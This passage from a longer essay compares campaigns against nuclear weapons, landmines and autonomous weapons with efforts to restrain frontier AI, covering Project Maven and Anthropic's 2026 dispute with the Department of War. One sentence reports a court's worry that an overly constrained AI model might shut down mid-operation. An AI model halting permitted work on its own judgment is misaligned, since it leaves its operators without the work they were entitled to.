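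Opponents of data centres needed much less money because they had local volunteers and could put the question on a ballot. Campaigners for rules on frontier AI have neither advantage in Congress, where a bill needs years of attention from people who can draft it, defend it in committee and notice if someone removes its audit requirements.

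## Campaigns against military competition

Voters in Ohio could overturn a data centre plan because the officials who approved it answered to them, but they have no such power over the Russian or Chinese armed forces. A government facing a campaign against a weapon can therefore always reply that restraint would help a rival. Campaigners against nuclear missiles, landmines and autonomous weapons have had to deal with this argument, as have people inside AI companies who tried to limit military use of their products.

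### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. The proposal was short enough to fit on a ballot paper, and because both countries would stop at the same time, Americans would not have to accept falling behind.

The nuclear freeze campaign spread quickly. In June 1982 up to a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. Ten states voted on freeze measures that September and November, and only Arizona rejected its measure. About 60 per cent of the some 18 million voters in those states were in favour. The votes were advisory, since states do not negotiate arms treaties.

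Congress gave the movement less than this support might suggest. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 and passed a weakened one the following May by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it.

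Opinion polls help explain why such a popular proposal had so little influence on politicians. About seven in ten Americans supported a freeze in 1982, but most opposed one if the Soviet Union could cheat without being caught or would end up stronger. The conservative men in Engagious's focus groups set much the same condition for limits on AI. Reagan argued that this particular freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, so he did not have to persuade Americans that the arms race was safe.

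### What *The Day After* did to its viewers

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors slowly die of radiation sickness. It was probably the largest public exposure to a frightening message in a single evening. Several groups of researchers had prepared surveys in advance.

William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University telephoned one national sample just before the film's broadcast and another just after, and found almost no difference in opinions on defence and arms control. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after, and found that the film and its publicity made nuclear war more salient but had limited effects on what people wanted the government to do. Both studies found weaker effects than Trippenbach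 and colleagues imply when they cite the film as a catastrophe warning that worked.

The surveys may understate the film's influence. Newspapers had discussed it for weeks, so many people in the "before" samples already knew what it would show. Most Americans also already favoured a freeze, which left fewer people to convert. Immediately after the film, ABC also broadcast a live discussion in which Secretary of State George Shultz presented the government's policy as the way to prevent such a war.

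The film's most important viewer was Reagan, who saw it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. So the film strengthened his wish to avoid war without turning him against the weapons. A president who watched an equally convincing film about uncontrolled AI might conclude that the United States needed to build the safest system first.

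### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Historians still disagree about what led to the treaty.

Reagan's admirers credit Western strength for the 1987 INF Treaty. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in November 1983, despite enormous protests, and this gave Moscow a reason to trade away its own. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, Soviet leaders might have kept their missiles. The treaty also closely resembled the "zero option" that Reagan proposed in 1981, in which neither side would have any such missiles.

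The timing doesn't fit this account. The American missiles were in place under two earlier Soviet leaders, and neither agreed to a deal. A deal became possible only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, and he made the decisive concessions, such as no longer insisting that Reagan first accept limits on missile defence. Gorbachev had a failing economy and a different view of security, including the idea that a country could not make itself safer by frightening its opponent.

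Protesters can also claim some credit for the treaty, though more indirectly. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in a 1991 article on the treaty that NATO governments adopted the zero option largely because of domestic pressure. Some American officials liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted, they could hardly withdraw an offer they had defended in public for six years.

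Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) examines the narrower question of why a government decides to seek arms talks at all, using American policy from Eisenhower to Reagan. Knopf found that protest could push a government toward talks by making refusal look risky at the next election, giving members of Congress a reason to demand negotiations in return for weapons money, and supplying ideas to officials who already wanted a deal. The 1983 vote for the MX missile fits the pattern of bargaining in Congress, because some of the Democrats who supported the missile had obtained promises from Reagan of a more flexible position in arms talks.

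On this evidence, the freeze movement probably helped get the United States to negotiate and keep negotiating, while the change in Moscow explains why the talks succeeded. That is a real achievement, but it fell far short of the movement's aim. There was no freeze in 1982, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986.

Public fear also had a result that few campaigners wanted. In March 1983 Reagan announced a programme to build defences against nuclear missiles. In *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), the journalist Frances FitzGerald argues that the freeze movement was part of the reason, because the programme let him promise an escape from nuclear danger without accepting a freeze. Politicians under pressure to make AI safer could likewise offer a large national programme for safe AI, which might speed up the race.

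### The landmine ban

Campaigners against landmines got a treaty faster by not waiting for the great powers to agree. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992. Its members first looked to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. But a conference on the CCW ended in 1996 with only modest new limits on mines.

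That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a complete ban. States that already wanted a ban negotiated the treaty under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. The United States joined late and asked for exceptions, above all for the mines that defended South Korea. The other states refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign either.

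The ban still had large effects. Members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the campaign's own monitors recorded about 9,000 casualties in 1999 but fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Some of that decline came from mine clearance and from wars ending. Even the United States, which never joined, used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades.

But the treaty depended on its members feeling reasonably safe. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. That year the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 1, with 19 abstentions, for the treaty's implementation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia cast the only vote against. Governments that had accepted the ban for more than a decade evidently changed their minds when a neighbour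 outside it became more threatening, and the treaty's wide international support did not reassure them.

### Killer robots at the United Nations

Many of the same people then turned to autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in 2013. It calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and regulate the rest so that humans keep meaningful control over the use of force.

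The campaign has won large majorities in the General Assembly. The table gives the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The figures come from Computer Weekly, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
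| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Support was about as high in 2026, when 163 states backed another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These totals make a ban look closer than it is. General Assembly resolutions are not binding. The 2025 text only called on states to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", so a state could vote for it and still oppose any particular rule. Stop Killer Robots called it a modest approach and was extremely disappointed that it did not demand a treaty.

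The few opponents and doubters matter disproportionately. Human Rights Watch reports that in the full Assembly's 2024 vote, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, while China, India, Israel, Iran, Türkiye and Ukraine were among those that abstained. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which are near Russia and are four of the countries now leaving the landmine treaty, also abstained. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2024, but it voted against the 2025 resolution, alongside Russia and Israel. Three of the four countries leaving the landmine treaty did not abstain in 2025, which may be more because the text was mild than because of their view of the weapons.

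### How consensus stopped a treaty

Detailed talks take place in Geneva under the CCW, where 128 states decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. If each state independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that none would object would be about 28 per cent. Real objections are less random, but a larger group is still more likely to include a government determined to block a decision.

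Under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes out of 128 would be enough. During the convention's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some of the states that were only open to it might not have voted in favor, but if all 98 were members of the convention, the vote could have passed without twelve of them.

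Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the week.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
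| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but his account of the final wording matches that of Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official. In Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Rauf says Russia insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia had also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates never formally adopted an agenda and spent the whole week in informal talks.

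The majority gives so much away because a treaty supporter who refuses to weaken the text gets no text, while an opponent who refuses to compromise loses nothing it wanted. Each concession therefore comes from the majority. According to Løvold, delegates murmured that Russia was playing a two-level game, because the head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions that would allow negotiations of any kind. This constraint gave Russia the kind of bargaining advantage Putnam described, though a government with no legislature to fear can impose such a constraint on itself whenever it likes.

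According to Jurist, Russia says existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Because decisions required consensus, it is hard to know how firmly each government would have held out alone. Once Russia had refused the word "negotiate", American diplomats did not need to refuse it themselves. An American campaigner who wanted to blame the US government for the outcome would have to rely on reports of closed-door talks.

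The result was a two-year mandate for an expert group, which will draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There has been some progress. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the group's previous mandate, from 2023, allowed it to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In September the group's members had also agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But in 2023, Stop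 Killer Robots notes, the UN Secretary-General asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, and they have not begun to negotiate one.

Public pressure in countries that already want a treaty could not have changed this. Pressure in the United States might have changed the American position, but Russia could still have blocked the text. The campaign's remaining options are to change the Russian government's mind or leave the convention, as the landmine campaigners did. Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly ready to leave, depending on what happens in the next two years.

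A treaty among willing states would probably do less to limit autonomous weapons than the landmine treaty did to limit mines. Mines killed people mostly in poor countries whose governments were glad to be rid of them. The states furthest ahead with autonomous weapons would stay out, and their neighbours would then have to decide whether to face such weapons without having any.

### Google and Project Maven

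People who build military technology can also refuse to continue. In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Google had a contract to help. When employees learned about Google's involvement, several thousand signed a letter to the chief executive in the spring of 2018. It began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned.

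Google's employees succeeded within months. In June 2018 the company told staff it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Few public campaigns have affected an AI company so quickly. The employees needed no new law or support from voters, because Google depended on engineers who could easily find other jobs, and the contract was small compared with the rest of its business.

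After the protest led Google to leave Project Maven, other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work, and the military came to use the system widely. The protest apparently did not prevent the technology from being built.

Google's restraint lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the promise about weapons from its principles. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. A year later Google was among the companies that accepted the department's terms when Anthropic would not. The staff had made military work embarrassing for one company, which is a weaker constraint than a rule that applies to all of them. It no longer held Google back once executives had a respectable reason to change course.

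### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War was narrower than the Maven protest, and management rather than staff set the limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic allowed uses including offensive cyber operations. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company eventually gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

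The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

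Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws. Courts have since ruled in opposite ways on the two designations.

| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, by two votes to one |
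| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term |
| Effect | Also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic | The department can keep Claude out of its supply chain |

The appeals court's majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, reasoning that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also worried that overly constrained models might shut down and make a military operation fail. Judge Karen Henderson replied in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being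 labeled a security threat.

This is an unusually strong form of race pressure. A supplier that sets limits ordinarily risks losing one customer to a less careful competitor, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation shortly before a planned public share offering. Rivals now have good reason to keep their doubts about military uses to themselves.

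The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and several technology trade associations. The appeals court accepted most of these briefs in April, but on the same day it refused to suspend the designation, and the department never dropped its demand.

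Publicity both hurt and helped Anthropic. The government told the San Francisco court that it could not trust the company partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", so speaking out gave officials a reason to punish it. But publicity also gave Anthropic its best evidence. Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on what Trump and Hegseth had said and done at the time to conclude that they wanted to make a public example of the company, which she found to be unlawful retaliation. The government could legally have switched to another supplier quietly, and outsiders might never have known why.

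Claude's usefulness seems to have protected Anthropic more than sympathy did. The judge noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, even though they had called the company a risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

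Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the two limits would still be only promises between a company and its customer. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used its model. Neither this dispute nor the one at Google was about how fast companies develop AI. Google kept building more capable systems after it left Project Maven, and Anthropic did the same while it was fighting Hegseth, so campaigners who want to slow AI development cannot count either refusal as progress.

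### Why some weapons are easier to restrain

Some of the differences between these cases have little to do with how well people campaigned.

| | Military value | Visible victims | Can outsiders check compliance? | Can campaigners organise in rival states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles, 1980s | Very high, but extra ones added little | Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Largely, with satellites and inspectors | Barely |
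| Landmines, 1990s | Limited for most armies | Thousands every year | Partly, since mines leave injuries behind | Not needed for a treaty of willing states |
| Autonomous weapons | High and growing | Some, but it is hard to show that software chose them | Only with access to software and records | Barely |
| Training of frontier AI | Potentially very high, along with commercial value | Few that people connect with the race | Partly, since large data centres are visible | Barely |

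A weapon's military value may be the hardest obstacle for campaigns against it. A general could give up landmines and still expect to win the next war. Deen quotes Hegseth's estimate that drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine. Most of those drones still have human pilots, but an enemy can jam the radio link, which gives both armies a reason to let drones finish attacks on their own. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Campaigners therefore have to act before these weapons become common, when there are the fewest victims to point to.

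Frontier AI differs from all three kinds of weapon because people also want it for non-military reasons. Families use it for help with homework, and pension funds could lose money if it were restricted, neither of which was true of nuclear missiles. The superpowers also had far more nuclear weapons than they needed when they gave some up, whereas a government that believes the next AI model could give it a lasting lead will not regard that model as surplus.

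Verification worked in the 1980s partly because the INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so an inspector who found even one had found a violation, whatever its intended use. The United States and the Soviet Union could also each keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. Autonomous weapons are harder to verify because a software update could remove a drone's need for human approval without changing how it looks. An inspector would need the code and probably records of real attacks, which an army at war would be very unlikely to share.

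Training general AI falls somewhere in between. It needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and satellites can detect the buildings and power lines that serve them. But an inspector inside one of these buildings could not tell by looking whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. States would need to agree on meters, records or software checks inside each other's most valuable facilities, and each would suspect the other of using inspections to steal secrets. A pause with matching limits on China might win over some critics of the Sanders-Casar bill, but it depends on solving that problem.

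Secrecy also weakens campaigns at home. In the simple race game, a political penalty of 1.5 points was enough to make restraint the better choice for a government. If voters discover secret racing only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.75, and the government races. Nuclear freeze campaigners could use published estimates of how many warheads each side had, but nobody outside an AI company knows how capable its unreleased models are unless the company or a whistleblower tells them. Military uses are even better hidden. Disclosure rules and whistleblower protections are therefore more useful to campaigners than their small direct effect on the race suggests, although they do not apply to foreign militaries.

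A rival's public may not be free to protest. In 1982 a small group in Moscow tried to start an independent peace movement, and the authorities harassed its members, arrested some and put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital. Critics of the nuclear freeze were right that protest therefore put pressure on only one side, but they were wrong to assume that the Soviet position could not change. It changed through a new leader and through advisers and scientists who had spent years talking to their Western counterparts.

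In 1986 some of those scientists helped answer the objection that nobody could verify a nuclear test ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American seismologists were soon recording there, before their government had an agreement allowing it. Chinese and American researchers could try something similar with AI, for example by testing in an ordinary commercial data centre whether a monitor can detect a large training run without reading the customer's data. They would need permission from both governments, but not a treaty, and campaigners could ask for that permission now.
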